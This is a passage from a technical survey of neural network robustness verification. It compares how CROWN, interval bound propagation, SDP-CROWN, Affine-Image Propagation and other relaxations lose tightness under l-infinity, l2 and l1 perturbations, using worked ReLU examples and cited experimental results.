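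Every function in this family is also valid on the ball, so the certificate is sound. But a function that stays below the margin on the ball may rise above it at a corner of the box, and the verifier then cannot use it, even if it would give the best bound. When the input set is itself a box, the restriction does not loosen the bound. Chiu and colleagues cite Salman and colleagues (2019), who found the usual choice of lines to be essentially optimal neuron by neuron. For an l2 ball, Chiu and colleagues conclude from the √n distance to the corners of the box that the certified bounds can be √n times more conservative.

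In the paper's inequalities, the verifier uses the box only to select the linear function, which it then minimises over the original ball. For the sum of 100 ReLUs, verifying the whole box would give −100, which is 10 times the exact l2 minimum of −10, while CROWN gives −55. In general, the whole-box bound is n^(1/p) times the exact minimum, and CROWN's bound is ½(1 + n^(1/p)) times the exact minimum, halfway between the two.

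Using the true ball in the last step tightens only the linear part of the bound. If we replace each ReLU(xᵢ) in s with |xᵢ|, which a network computes as ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ), the upper lines for each pair are (xᵢ + 1)/2 and (1 − xᵢ)/2, which add up to 1. The linear bound is then the constant −n, so its minimum is −n over any ball. The exact minimum is still −n^(1−1/p), so the ratio is the full n^(1/p), which is 10 for l2 and 100 for l1 when n = 100. The √n in the paper is therefore attainable for l2, even with one hidden layer.

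The theorem behind that √n bounds only the offset. For a single layer of ReLUs around a clean input of 0, the offset from bound propagation is at most √n times as large as the best offset that is valid on the l2 ball with the same slopes. In the sum of 100 ReLUs, bound propagation gives an offset of −50 and the best valid offset is −5. A method that uses −5 gets the exact minimum of −10.

It also matters whether the box is drawn around the input or around the pre-activations. CROWN's lines depend on the pre-activation intervals, and it computes the first layer's intervals from the true input ball. A neuron that receives x₁ + x₂ ranges over [−1.41, 1.41] in the unit l2 ball. If the verifier had first put a box around the input, the interval would be [−2, 2]. In the sum of ReLUs, the two boxes coincide only because the first layer passes the coordinates on unchanged. Chiu and colleagues (2026)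 give the more accurate explanation, in which the box surrounds the set of pre-activations at each layer.

### Interval propagation between layers

After the first layer, CROWN's backward passes still compute each interval from the true ball, while IBP uses only the previous layer's intervals.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes the IBP rule in terms of the centre and half-width of each interval. A linear layer with weights W maps input half-widths r to output half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. When every input has half-width ε, each neuron's output half-width is ε times the sum of its absolute weights, which is the dual-norm formula for the l-infinity ball. IBP therefore uses the l-infinity formula at every layer after the first, whatever the norm in the threat model.

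An example in the appendix of the SDP-CROWN paper isolates the cost of this. The network has three linear layers with ReLUs between them, the clean input is (1, 1) and the radius is 1. The first layer swaps the two inputs. Neither input can fall below 0 in any of the three balls, so the first ReLUs are stable and change nothing. The second layer computes

z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁,

and the output is −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), which equals −|x₁ − x₂|. Its exact minimum is −2 for l-infinity, −1.41 for l2 and −1 for l1.

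With IBP, both inputs have the interval [0, 2] and half-width 1, so the rule gives z₁ and z₂ half-widths of 2. The intervals for z₁ and z₂ are [−2, 2], and their upper lines are z₁/2 + 1 and z₂/2 + 1. Since z₁ + z₂ is always 0, the lines add up to 2, and the bound is −2. This is exact for l-infinity. The intervals are the same for l2 and l1, so the bound is also −2, which is 1.41 times the exact minimum for l2 and 2 times the exact minimum for l1.

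If the verifier instead computes the intervals from the input, the bounds are exact for all three norms. The function x₁ − x₂ has weights (1, −1), whose dual norm r is 2 for l-infinity, 1.41 for l2 and 1 for l1. Each neuron has the interval [−r, r] and the upper line (z + r)/2, so the two upper lines add up to r. The bounds are therefore −2, −1.41 and −1.

Chiu and colleagues used IBP intervals in this example for simplicity, and report that SDP-CROWN tightens ordinary bound propagation by a factor of exactly √2. CROWN gains the same factor if it computes its intervals from the true ball, so all of the loss in this example comes from interval propagation. In the sum of n ReLUs, however, the intervals are exact and all of the loss comes from the neuron-by-neuron lines, so fixing one source of looseness does not remove the other.

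Interval bound propagation (IBP) is not always exact for l-infinity either. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and an l-infinity radius of 2. IBP bounds the output between −56 and 32, while its true range is about −33 to 18.9. The l-infinity formula is the right one for a box of inputs, but the ReLU outputs of a hidden layer rarely fill the box that IBP computes for them.

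For l2, interval propagation can make the bounds very loose in image classifiers, even if the first layer uses the correct dual norm. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that Zhu and colleagues consider, each first-layer neuron takes its input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels with three colour values each, or 27 of the 3,072 inputs. The sum of 27 absolute weights is at most √27 times their Euclidean length. An l-infinity ball of radius ε/√27 therefore produces first-layer intervals no wider than those from an l2 ball of radius ε. The later steps of IBP are the same for both norms, so whenever IBP certifies an image at l2 radius ε, it also certifies the image at l-infinity radius ε/√27.

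IBP can certify l2 robustness only for images that also withstand a much larger l-infinity attack. For an l2 radius of ε = 0.25, the l-infinity radius is 0.048, or about 12/255. The corners of that l-infinity box are an l2 distance of 2.67 from the clean image, more than ten times the original radius. An l2 attacker can concentrate the budget on one patch or divide it among many, but the intervals include perturbations that use the full budget on every patch at once.

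Zhu and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how IBP would perform at an l2 radius of 0.25, for which the equivalent l-infinity radius is 12/255. The best IBP-trained models at the time had certified accuracies of 33 per cent at l-infinity radius 8/255 and 23 per cent at 16/255. Randomised smoothing reached 61 per cent at that l2 radius, so they concluded that IBP would be at least 28 to 38 percentage points behind. They did not check this by training an l2 model with IBP, and the comparison also involves different training methods, but the argument about intervals does not depend on the estimate.

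### When both losses occur together

Placing two copies of the three-layer example side by side gives a network with both losses. It has four inputs and computes −|x₁ − x₂| − |x₃ − x₄|, and we use a clean input of (1, 1, 1, 1) and a radius of 1. The attacker now has to divide one budget between two pairs of neurons.

| Ball of radius 1 | Exact minimum | CROWN, intervals from the true ball | CROWN, intervals from IBP |
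|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| l2 | −2 | −2.83 | −4 |
| l1 | −1 | −2 | −4 |

For l2, each difference can reach 1.41 if the attacker puts the whole perturbation into it. The intervals from the true ball have this correct limit, but the lines let both differences reach 1.41 together, which makes the bound 1.41 times too large. IBP raises each limit to 2, which multiplies the bound by another 1.41, so the final bound is twice the exact minimum. For l1, the lines and IBP each contribute a factor of 2, so the bound is four times the exact minimum. With k copies, the factor from the lines grows to √k for l2 and k for l1, while the factor from interval propagation stays the same.

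Verifiers differ in which of these losses they incur. Xu and colleagues describe computing every pre-activation interval with a backward pass, which avoids interval propagation. Marzari and colleagues describe linear relaxation as using IBP to find the intervals and then running the backward pass. CROWN-IBP, a method for training certifiable networks, also takes its intervals from IBP, to save computation. An l2 result obtained with "CROWN" may therefore include only the loss from the linear relaxation, or also the loss from interval propagation, depending on how the software computed the intermediate intervals.

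## When the preference for l-infinity weakens or reverses

In the sum of n ReLUs, each neuron takes a single input coordinate, so the set of pre-activations has the same shape as the input ball. For l-infinity that shape is a box, which separate intervals describe exactly. Most layers mix their input coordinates, which can turn an l-infinity ball into a set that its bounding box fits poorly, or an l1 ball into a box. Whether neuron-by-neuron bounds favour l-infinity therefore depends on the layer's weights.

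### How far the box overshoots

Suppose a layer computes zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, and the output weights its neurons by c₁ to cₘ. Over an l_p ball of radius ε, neuron i can move by up to ε‖wᵢ‖_q. If the neurons moved independently, as the box allows, the weighted sum of pre-activations could move by ε times the sum of |cᵢ|‖wᵢ‖_q. In fact, the weighted sum is a single linear function of the input with weights Wᵀc = c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ, so it can move by only ε‖Wᵀc‖_q. The box overstates the movement by the factor

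R_p = Σ|cᵢ|‖wᵢ‖_q / ‖Wᵀc‖_q.

R_p is at least 1 by the triangle inequality. This ratio and its values below come from direct calculation, not from a published analysis.

For l-infinity, R_p = 1 if no input coordinate raises one neuron's contribution to the sum while lowering another's. For l2, R_p = 1 requires all the vectors cᵢwᵢ to point in the same direction. For l1, it requires one coordinate to have the largest absolute weight in every neuron and to affect the sum with the same sign through each. For example, two neurons with weights (1, 2) and (3, 1) and c = (1, 1) give an R_p of 1 for l-infinity, 1.08 for l2 and 1.25 for l1.

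R_p also limits how loose the ReLU bound can be. If every clean pre-activation is 0 and the output is −Σcᵢ ReLU(zᵢ), with all cᵢ positive, the ReLUs' upper lines bound the fall in the output by ½ε(Σcᵢ‖wᵢ‖_q + ‖Wᵀc‖_q). The largest true fall is at least ε‖Wᵀc‖_q, because ReLU(z) ≥ z. The bound is therefore at most ½(1 + R_p) times the largest true fall, with equality if no pre-activation is negative at the input that causes that fall.

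### Rotations

If the layer passes n coordinates through unchanged and every cᵢ is 1, R_p is n^(1/p), which gives the looseness ratio ½(1 + n^(1/p)) derived earlier. Rotating the input by 45 degrees in two dimensions reverses the order of the norms. Up to scale, the rotated neurons are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Their sum is 2x₁, which can move by up to 2 in every unit ball. Each neuron's interval has a half-width of 2 for l-infinity, 1.41 for l2 and 1 for l1, so R_p is 2, 1.41 and 1 respectively.

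The rotation turns the l-infinity square into a diamond and the l1 diamond into a square, while the l2 disc stays round. CROWN's looseness ratios for −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) are then 1.5 for l-infinity, 1.21 for l2 and 1 for l1. The bounds for the network f in the earlier backward-pass example were loosest for l-infinity because its first layer contains the same rotation.

The reversal also occurs in higher dimensions. A Hadamard matrix has entries of 1 and −1 and perpendicular rows. Dividing the standard 64 × 64 version by 8 gives a layer that preserves Euclidean lengths but spreads every input over all 64 neurons. With all cᵢ equal to 1, it compares with the unchanged coordinates as follows:

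| Unit ball, n = 64 | R_p, coordinates unchanged | Looseness ratio | R_p, Hadamard layer | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 1 | 1 | 64 | 7.2 |
| l2 | 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| l1 | 64 | 32.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the Hadamard layer, the worst l-infinity input sets 36 pre-activations to 1 and 28 to −1. The true fall is therefore 36, while CROWN's bound is 260. The l2 values are the same for both layers because each preserves lengths and so maps the l2 ball onto itself. Any such layer in n dimensions has R₂ = √n for this choice of c.

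### Dense layers

A fully connected layer with random weights removes the difference in R_p between norms. Let m neurons read the same inputs through independent Gaussian weights, again with every cᵢ equal to 1. Each entry of Wᵀc is a sum of m random weights that partly cancel, so it is typically √m times as large as a single weight. The half-widths of the separate intervals add without cancelling, so their sum grows in proportion to m. R_p is therefore about √m for every p.

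For l1, the ReLU bound is tighter than this suggests. An l1 attacker who changes one pixel raises about half the neurons at once, and the ReLUs block the decrease in the others. With 784 inputs, 1,000 neurons and clean pre-activations of 0, CROWN's looseness ratio is at most about 4.4 for l1. Chevet's inequality, a standard bound for Gaussian matrices, shows that the ratio is at least about 10 for l-infinity and 11 for l2. For a random dense layer, CROWN is therefore almost equally loose for l-infinity and l2, and tighter for l1.

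Trained layers are not random, and training can align the signs of their weights. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares the box that IBP computes layer by layer with the smallest box that contains the true outputs. For one output of a two-layer linear network, the width of the IBP box divided by the width of the smallest box is exactly R_∞. The paper defines a related measure of tightness and finds that it increases during IBP training. A defence trained this way may therefore have much tighter l-infinity bounds than its architecture alone suggests, so part of the preference for l-infinity in certified models may come from training. The comparison covers only boxes, so it does not show how IBP training affects l2 bounds.

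### Convolutional layers and separate patches

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at many positions in an image. Suppose that P patches share no pixels and that m₀ random filters read each one. Within a patch, the filters behave like a small dense layer and contribute a factor of about √m₀. Across patches, the vector Wᵀc repeats the same block P times, so its dual norm is P^(1/q) times that of one block, while the sum of the half-widths is P times as large. This gives

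R_p ≈ √m₀ · P^(1/p).

A CIFAR-10 image divides into 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. With 16 filters, R_p is about 4 for l-infinity, 32 for l2 and 256 for l1. An l-infinity attacker can make the worst change to every patch at once. An attacker who splits the radius evenly across the patches has an eighth of it for each patch under l2 and a sixty-fourth under l1, but the separate intervals still allow the full radius in every patch.

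Real convolutional windows usually overlap. CNN-A, the network Chiu and colleagues (2026) use in their l2 experiments, begins with 16 filters of 4 × 4 pixels with a stride of two, so each pixel away from the border lies in four windows. For random filters, this overlap doubles R_p to about 8 for l-infinity and 64 for l2. The ratio between these values is still 8, the square root of (number of inputs / number of inputs each neuron reads).

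This difference should shrink in later layers, where each neuron depends on a larger part of the image. A neuron in CNN-A's second convolutional layer depends on a region of up to 10 × 10 pixels. If we ignore the ReLUs in between, the same calculation gives a factor of about 3.2 for this region instead of 8. The next layer is fully connected, so its factor is 1. However, 6,144 of the network's 6,244 hidden neurons are in the two convolutional layers. This may explain why convolutional networks would show the preference for l-infinity strongly even though their last layers are dense.

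Chiu and colleagues indirectly support this explanation. They observe that in the matrix WᵀW of a convolutional layer, two inputs interact only if some filter window covers both. With a 4 × 4 filter, each input therefore interacts only with inputs in a 7 × 7 neighbourhood, and the matrix's large entries lie near the diagonal. They use this structure to speed up their verifier, not to explain differences between norms.

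Their l2 results also include one fully connected network, on which α-CROWN certified almost nothing. This is consistent with the calculation, which predicts loose bounds for dense layers under both l2 and l-infinity. Testing the calculation would require verifying the same network under both norms, at radii where attacks succeed about equally often.

### When few neurons are unstable

The shape of the pre-activation set matters only if the verifier must relax some ReLUs. If every neuron is stable, the network is linear over the ball and CROWN is exact for every norm. In the sum of 100 ReLUs, this changes quickly once neurons become unstable. If every clean input is 0.5 instead of 0, all the neurons are stable up to radius 0.5.

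| Radius | Looseness ratio, l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.75 | 9.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 25.75 |

At radius 0.6, each upper line is only 0.05 above the ReLU at the clean input, but the 100 gaps add up to 5. By comparison, the l2 attacker can lower the output by 6 and the l1 attacker by 0.6. An error that is negligible for one neuron can therefore dominate the bound when the attacker's budget is shared.

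Measurements on trained networks show the same dependence on radius for l2. Chiu and colleagues plotted bounds averaged over 20 images and nine wrong classes per image, and found that all the verifiers gave similar bounds at small radii. As the radius grew, α-CROWN's bounds fell much faster than their own method's. They also note that splitting unstable neurons into cases, as complete verifiers do, becomes less effective at large radii because the number of unstable neurons rises rapidly.

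Which norm leaves more neurons unstable also depends on the architecture. The usual CIFAR-10 radii are 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2. If a first-layer neuron has random weights with Euclidean norm 1, an l2 attack can change its pre-activation by 0.5, however many inputs it has. An l-infinity attack can change it by about 0.17 if the neuron covers a 4 × 4 patch in three colours, but by about 1.4 if it covers all 3,072 inputs. The two attacks have equal effect at about 400 inputs. At these radii, l2 therefore tends to leave more first-layer neurons unstable in a convolutional network, while l-infinity tends to leave more of them unstable in a dense network.

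### Depth

Even when the input set is a box, the pre-activations of later layers rarely fill one. This loosens IBP's bounds the most, because IBP draws a new box at every layer. If a network rotates its two inputs by 45 degrees eight times, the result is the original input. IBP multiplies the half-width by √2 at each rotation and ends with a box 16 times too wide, although the true half-width never exceeds √2 times its starting value. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves more generally that for orthogonal layers, which preserve lengths, IBP's bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers even when the smallest box containing the true outputs does not grow. The paper treats this as relevant to ordinary networks because orthogonal weights are a natural starting point for training.

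CROWN's backward pass avoids this growth in a purely linear network. In a network with ReLUs, however, the lines it uses to bound them in earlier layers affect the intervals in later layers, and Roth warns that errors can therefore grow from layer to layer.

*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) analyses this accumulation for l-infinity. It concentrates on relaxations whose upper and lower lines are parallel, enclosing the activation in a strip. The widths of these strips at each layer limit how far the computed box can exceed the smallest box containing the network's true outputs. Tang concludes that tightness can depend heavily on the trained network's configuration, including its weights, dimensions and number of layers. The paper is preliminary, and its limit on the error need not match the error in practice, but it supports the view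 that choosing l-infinity does not by itself guarantee a tight bound.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines or better solvers can reduce this looseness only to a point. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, determined the best bound that any neuron-by-neuron relaxation can give. For an unstable ReLU, the smallest convex region that contains its graph is a triangle, bounded below by the ReLU and above by the usual upper line. A verifier can solve a linear program to minimise the margin over all activations inside these triangles. Methods such as CROWN and Fast-Lin compute lower bounds on that program's minimum, so they cannot do better than solving it exactly.

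Some verifiers instead solve a dual problem, in which they maximise a lower bound over a set of multipliers. Salman and colleagues proved that even when the dual starts from the original network with its exact activations, its best value equals that of the optimal neuron-by-neuron relaxation, so it does not avoid the loss from the triangles. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over separate windows. It assumes only that the perturbation set is convex, so the limit also applies to l2 and l1.

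They then measured the barrier for l-infinity, using more than 22 CPU-years of computation. Their most thorough method solved separate linear programs for every hidden neuron's interval before solving the final one. They compared it with a faster method by Wong and Kolter, which chooses its dual variables by a fixed rule, and with an exact mixed-integer solver limited to an hour per problem. Where the exact solver ran out of time, it left a range for the true robust accuracy. The table converts their error rates on MNIST into accuracies:

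| Network and training | l-infinity radius | True robust accuracy (%) | Certified by the best relaxation (%) | Certified by the faster method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained on PGD attacks | 0.1 | 69.2–85.6 | 39.9 | 32.5 |
| Two hidden layers, trained on PGD attacks | 0.1 | 65.6–83.8 | 38.4 | 28.7 |
| Two hidden layers, trained normally | 0.03 | 51.3–79.6 | 34.3 | 24.2 |
| Two hidden layers, trained with the relaxation | 0.1 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 81.7 |

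The first row shows that l-infinity bounds can be loose even in a shallow network. This network has one hidden layer of 500 fully connected neurons, and a verifier can compute their intervals exactly. Even so, at least 29 per cent of the test images are robust but uncertified under the best relaxation. The calculation for random dense layers also predicts a substantial l-infinity loss, with R_∞ of about 22 for 500 neurons, although this network's weights are trained rather than random.

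The last two rows come from networks with the same architecture. Training with the relaxation reduced the shortfall from at least 17 percentage points to about 3, even though the radius was more than three times as large. At radius 0.3, another network trained this way had a true robust accuracy of 40.2 per cent, and the best relaxation certified 39.8 per cent. The barrier limits the bound for a given network, but training can produce networks where that limit is very close to the exact margin.

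The paper also compared certified radii with the smallest radii at which PGD succeeded, using ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, the best relaxation certified radii that were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those PGD found for networks trained normally or on attacks, and less than 1.5 times smaller for networks trained with the relaxation. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2. Li and colleagues describe the 1.5 to 5 range as a shortfall against complete verification, but this experiment compared the relaxation with an attack, so the factors may overstate how loose the relaxation is.

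The barrier does not apply to verifiers that constrain several neurons jointly. Such constraints can also help under l-infinity when a layer's weights make its neurons' values depend on each other.

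## Bounds that keep the coupling between neurons

Several kinds of verifier constrain neurons jointly, and they differ in how much coupling they keep and how much computation they need. For l2 perturbations, the change to CROWN that needs the least computation keeps its slopes and recomputes only the offset, the term that made the bound on the sum of 100 ReLUs so loose.

### SDP-CROWN: the same slopes with a new offset

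Let z be the vector of a layer's pre-activations, and suppose the output weights the layer's ReLUs by c₁ to cₙ. CROWN finds slopes g and an offset h such that

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h

throughout the box formed by the neurons' intervals. SDP-CROWN, the method that Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps g and looks for a higher offset. The new offset has to be valid only on an l2 ball of radius ρ around the clean pre-activations ẑ. The highest valid offset is the minimum of c·ReLU(z) − g·z over that ball.

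This function is a sum of one term per neuron, but the verifier cannot minimise the terms separately while the ball ties the neurons together. It can instead charge each neuron for moving. Choose a price λ > 0, add ½λ‖z − ẑ‖₂² to the function, and minimise the result over all z, ignoring the ball. Then subtract ½λρ², which is the most that the added charge can be inside the ball. What remains can't exceed the true minimum, so it is a valid offset. The squared distance is also a sum of one term per neuron, so each neuron's minimum has a closed form, and the offset is

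h = ½λ(‖ẑ‖₂² − ρ²) − (φ₁² + … + φₙ²)/(2λ), where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

This is the paper's main theorem. Chiu and colleagues derive it from a semidefinite programming (SDP) relaxation, which gives the method its name, but the Lagrange multiplier argument gives the same formula. Every positive λ gives a valid offset, so the verifier can tune λ by gradient steps along with the slopes and stop at any time. The method adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full SDP relaxation of n neurons needs about n².

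### Why the gain is at most √n

If every clean pre-activation is 0, the best multiplier is λ = ‖m‖₂/ρ, where m is the vector with entries min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0). The offset is then −ρ‖m‖₂, and Chiu and colleagues prove that no higher offset is valid on the ball for the same slopes.

With CROWN's slopes, m equals min(g, 0), which keeps the negative entries of g and sets the others to 0. CROWN's own offset on the enclosing box is −ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₁. SDP-CROWN replaces this sum of absolute values with a Euclidean length. For the sum of 100 ReLUs, where every entry of g is −½, the Euclidean length gives the offset of −5 that makes the bound exact.

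The gain is the ratio of these two norms, which is at most √n and reaches √n when all n entries are equal and nonzero. If one ReLU has weight −1 and 99 others have weight −0.01, the gain is only 1.98. With a single negative weight, the offset does not change. The paper correctly gives √n as the maximum when it presents the theorem, but its later discussion of the experiments says "at least a factor of √n", which contradicts the theorem.

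The proof covers one layer of ReLUs whose clean pre-activations are all 0, which is rare in a real network. The formula for h holds for any centre, but Chiu and colleagues could not calculate the gain in general and measured it instead. The bound is still exact in some cases where the centre is not 0. For example, if all 100 clean inputs are 0.5 and the radius is 1, CROWN's offset is −37.5. With λ = 2.5, SDP-CROWN's offset is −15, which raises the bound from −82.5 to the exact minimum of −60.

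### Balls in deeper layers

In a deeper network, SDP-CROWN needs a ball for every hidden layer. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length, and applying ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. An input perturbation of length ε can therefore move the pre-activations of layer k by at most ε times the product of the first k spectral norms. SDP-CROWN uses this bound as ρ.

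The product is quick to compute, but it can be far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Chiu and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 experiments by retraining every network with a penalty on its spectral norms. In their 2026 paper, the product is 1.14 for an MNIST network trained with the penalty and 1,132 for a network with the same architecture trained normally.

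An oversized ball can make the offset worse than CROWN's. Suppose 100 neurons each have an interval of half-width 1 around 0 and a ReLU weight of −1. CROWN's offset is −50, while the ball's is −5ρ, which is lower once ρ exceeds 10. The appendix of the SDP-CROWN paper deals with this by adding the intervals as constraints, so the linear bound has to hold only where the ball overlaps the box they form. The appendix also replaces the ball with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons, which can be narrow along the axes of neurons whose values vary little.

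### Affine-Image Propagation

An axis-aligned ellipsoid still fits badly when a layer makes its neurons move together, because the reachable set is then tilted. *Affine-Image Propagation* (Chiu et al., 2026) addresses this problem for networks not trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. The method keeps the neurons' intervals and the axis-aligned ellipsoid, and adds the constraint that the pre-activations equal Wx + b for some x in the set carried over from the previous layer. For an l2 input ball, this describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. In later layers, the constraint adds no error, but any error in the previous layer's set remains.

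A layer with two neurons shows the difference between these sets. The SDP-CROWN paper uses the weights

z₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, z₂ = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

to illustrate the shapes. Let the input set be the unit l2 ball around 0 and the output −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), whose exact minimum is −2. With CROWN's slopes, the bounds are as follows:

| Set on which the linear bound must hold | Bound |
|---|---|
| Intervals only (CROWN) | −2.14 |
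| Ball from the spectral norm | −2.14 |
| Ball and intervals | −2.08 |
| Axis-aligned ellipsoid | −2.04 |
| Ellipsoid and intervals | −2.03 |
| Affine image of the input ball | −2.00 |

The spectral norm here is 1.62. The paper's figure of 1.53 must be wrong because z₂ alone can reach 1.58. The ball gives no improvement over CROWN because this layer moves z₂ much further than z₁. The ellipsoid allows for that difference but ignores the tilt. After rescaling by its axes, the ellipsoid is 1.62 times as wide as the true set in the worst direction. Chiu and colleagues show that this factor is the condition number of the rescaled weight matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretch, so it can be arbitrarily large.

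To use the new constraint, the method gives each neuron its own multiplier λⱼ. It adds ½Σλⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² to the function, minimises neuron by neuron as before, and subtracts the largest value the added term can take over all reachable z. For an l2 input ball of radius ε, that value is half the largest eigenvalue of ε²WᵀΛW, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. In the example, multipliers of 1 for z₁ and 1/3 for z₂ make ε²WᵀΛW diagonal, with entries 1 and 1/3. The largest value of the added term is then ½, the offset is −1, and the bound is exactly −2.

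Constraining the eigenvalue exactly at every tuning step would require solving a large semidefinite program, so the method uses an upper bound instead. The bound is the largest row sum of the matrix, where each sum adds the diagonal entry to the absolute values of the other entries. Adjustable weights on the rows and columns tighten the bound, and the verifier tunes them together with the dual variables. In a convolutional layer, most entries of each row are 0, so the bound is quick to compute and often close to the eigenvalue.

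Dense layers are less favourable. For 100 neurons with random Gaussian weights on 784 pixels, the row sums are about 4.4 times the largest eigenvalue by direct calculation. The method retains the axis-aligned ellipsoid, which may give the tighter bound in this case.

The 2026 method also chooses its slopes freely, whereas SDP-CROWN uses slopes that α-CROWN chose for a box. Suppose two neurons have clean pre-activations of 0.5, the ball has radius 1, and the output is again −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). The exact minimum is −2.414. CROWN's upper lines have slope 0.75 and give −2.561. SDP-CROWN with the same slope gives −2.436, and changing the slope to 0.7 makes its bound exact. SDP-CROWN's offset formula already holds for every slope, and the 2025 paper mentions tuning the slopes as an option.

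The theorem behind Affine-Image Propagation guarantees that the bound is valid for any slopes and any positive multipliers. One setting of the parameters reproduces CROWN's offset and another reproduces the ellipsoid's, so with well-tuned parameters the new bound for a layer is at least as tight as both. Chiu and colleagues do not prove how close the bound comes to the exact minimum. On the networks without Lipschitz training, they imposed the constraint only on the first layer and used the ball from the spectral norms on the others. The method currently works only for ReLU networks.

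The paper extends the theorem to every l_p input ball with p ≥ 1, which can tighten l-infinity bounds too. For −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) over the l-infinity ball of radius 1, the exact minimum is −2, CROWN's bound is −3, and the extended theorem's bound is −2.41. The remaining error comes from the semidefinite relaxation.

### Semidefinite and linear programs

A full semidefinite relaxation keeps more of the coupling between neurons but takes much more computation. It uses the fact that y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions, y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, so the relaxation introduces a matrix with an entry for each product of two neurons' values. If the entries were true products, the matrix would have rank one. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues,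 which is a convex condition. An l2 ball is easy to express in this form because a squared Euclidean length is a sum of diagonal entries.

The running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, and Chiu and colleagues describe these methods as impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. The relaxation also needs good intervals for the hidden neurons, and computing each of them with another semidefinite program would take too much computation. The semidefinite verifier in the 2025 experiments therefore used intervals computed with linear programs.

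The linear-programming verifier in those experiments (strictly a second-order cone program, because of the l2 constraint) keeps the true l2 ball at the input and replaces each ReLU with its triangle relaxation. It also solves a separate program for each hidden neuron's interval. It solves the relaxation exactly, so a better solver could not improve on the −55 that both it and CROWN give for the sum of 100 ReLUs. For l-infinity, experiments by Salman and colleagues suggest that relaxations of this kind face an inherent barrier.

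*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) tightens the relaxation of a single neuron by considering all its inputs instead of only their weighted sum. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], the usual linear upper bound is 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, this bound is 1 but the ReLU is 0. The functions 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂ are also valid upper bounds, and the smaller of the two equals the ReLU at all four corners of the input square.

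Their relaxation is the tightest possible for one neuron over a box of inputs, and they report that it verifies many more cases with a modest increase in computation. It keeps the coupling among a neuron's inputs, but not a budget that the inputs share. In the sum of n ReLUs, each neuron has only one input, so the new relaxation is the same as the old triangle relaxation and does not improve the l2 bound.

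### Cutting planes and branch and bound

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every reachable set of activations satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. One cut is enough for the sum of 100 ReLUs over the unit l2 ball. The activations always add up to at most 10, and a linear program with this inequality gives the exact minimum of −10. An output that weights the neurons unequally would need a different cut, and describing an l2 ball accurately in many dimensions takes a very large number of cuts.

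GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, two verifiers that extend CROWN, use a mixed-integer solver to find cuts. In their 2025 experiments, Chiu and colleagues added the l2 constraint to the solver's problem so that the cuts would reflect the l2 ball instead of its enclosing box. Their 2026 paper leaves out GCP-CROWN because its procedure "cannot generate proper cuts" for l2 perturbations. Both accounts may be true, since a solver can be given the constraint without deriving cuts from it, but neither paper explains the difference.

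These verifiers also use branch and bound, which splits unstable neurons into "on" and "off" cases until it reaches a definite answer, but a shared budget can make the number of cases enormous. Suppose the margin is 11 minus the sum of 100 ReLUs, again over the unit l2 ball around 0. Its exact minimum is 1, while CROWN's bound is −44. Each unsplit neuron lowers the offset by ½, and the bound can be positive only if at most 17 neurons remain unsplit. Every branch therefore needs at least 83 splits, which gives at least 2⁸³ (about 10²⁵) cases, whereas SDP-CROWN certifies this input without any splits.

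Chiu and colleagues combine joint constraints with splitting by adding the affine-image bound to β-CROWN's branch-and-bound procedure, which uses one extra multiplier for each split. They keep the neurons' own multipliers at the values tuned before the first split, so the verifier has to do the slow computation of the row sums only once.

### Global Lipschitz bounds

The simplest way to keep an l2 budget is to track only the length of the perturbation. The most basic Lipschitz verifier takes the margin at the clean input and subtracts ε times the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms and the Euclidean length of the output weights. For the sum of 100 ReLUs, this gives 0 − 1 × 1 × 10 = −10. The bound is exact and doesn't require relaxing the ReLUs.

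This method does not use the direction of the perturbation or the state of each neuron. For the two-neuron layer in the table above, it gives −2.29, which is worse than CROWN's −2.14. If all 100 clean inputs in the sum of ReLUs were −2, no perturbation of length 1 could switch on any neuron. CROWN would correctly bound the change in the output at zero, while the Lipschitz bound would still subtract 10.

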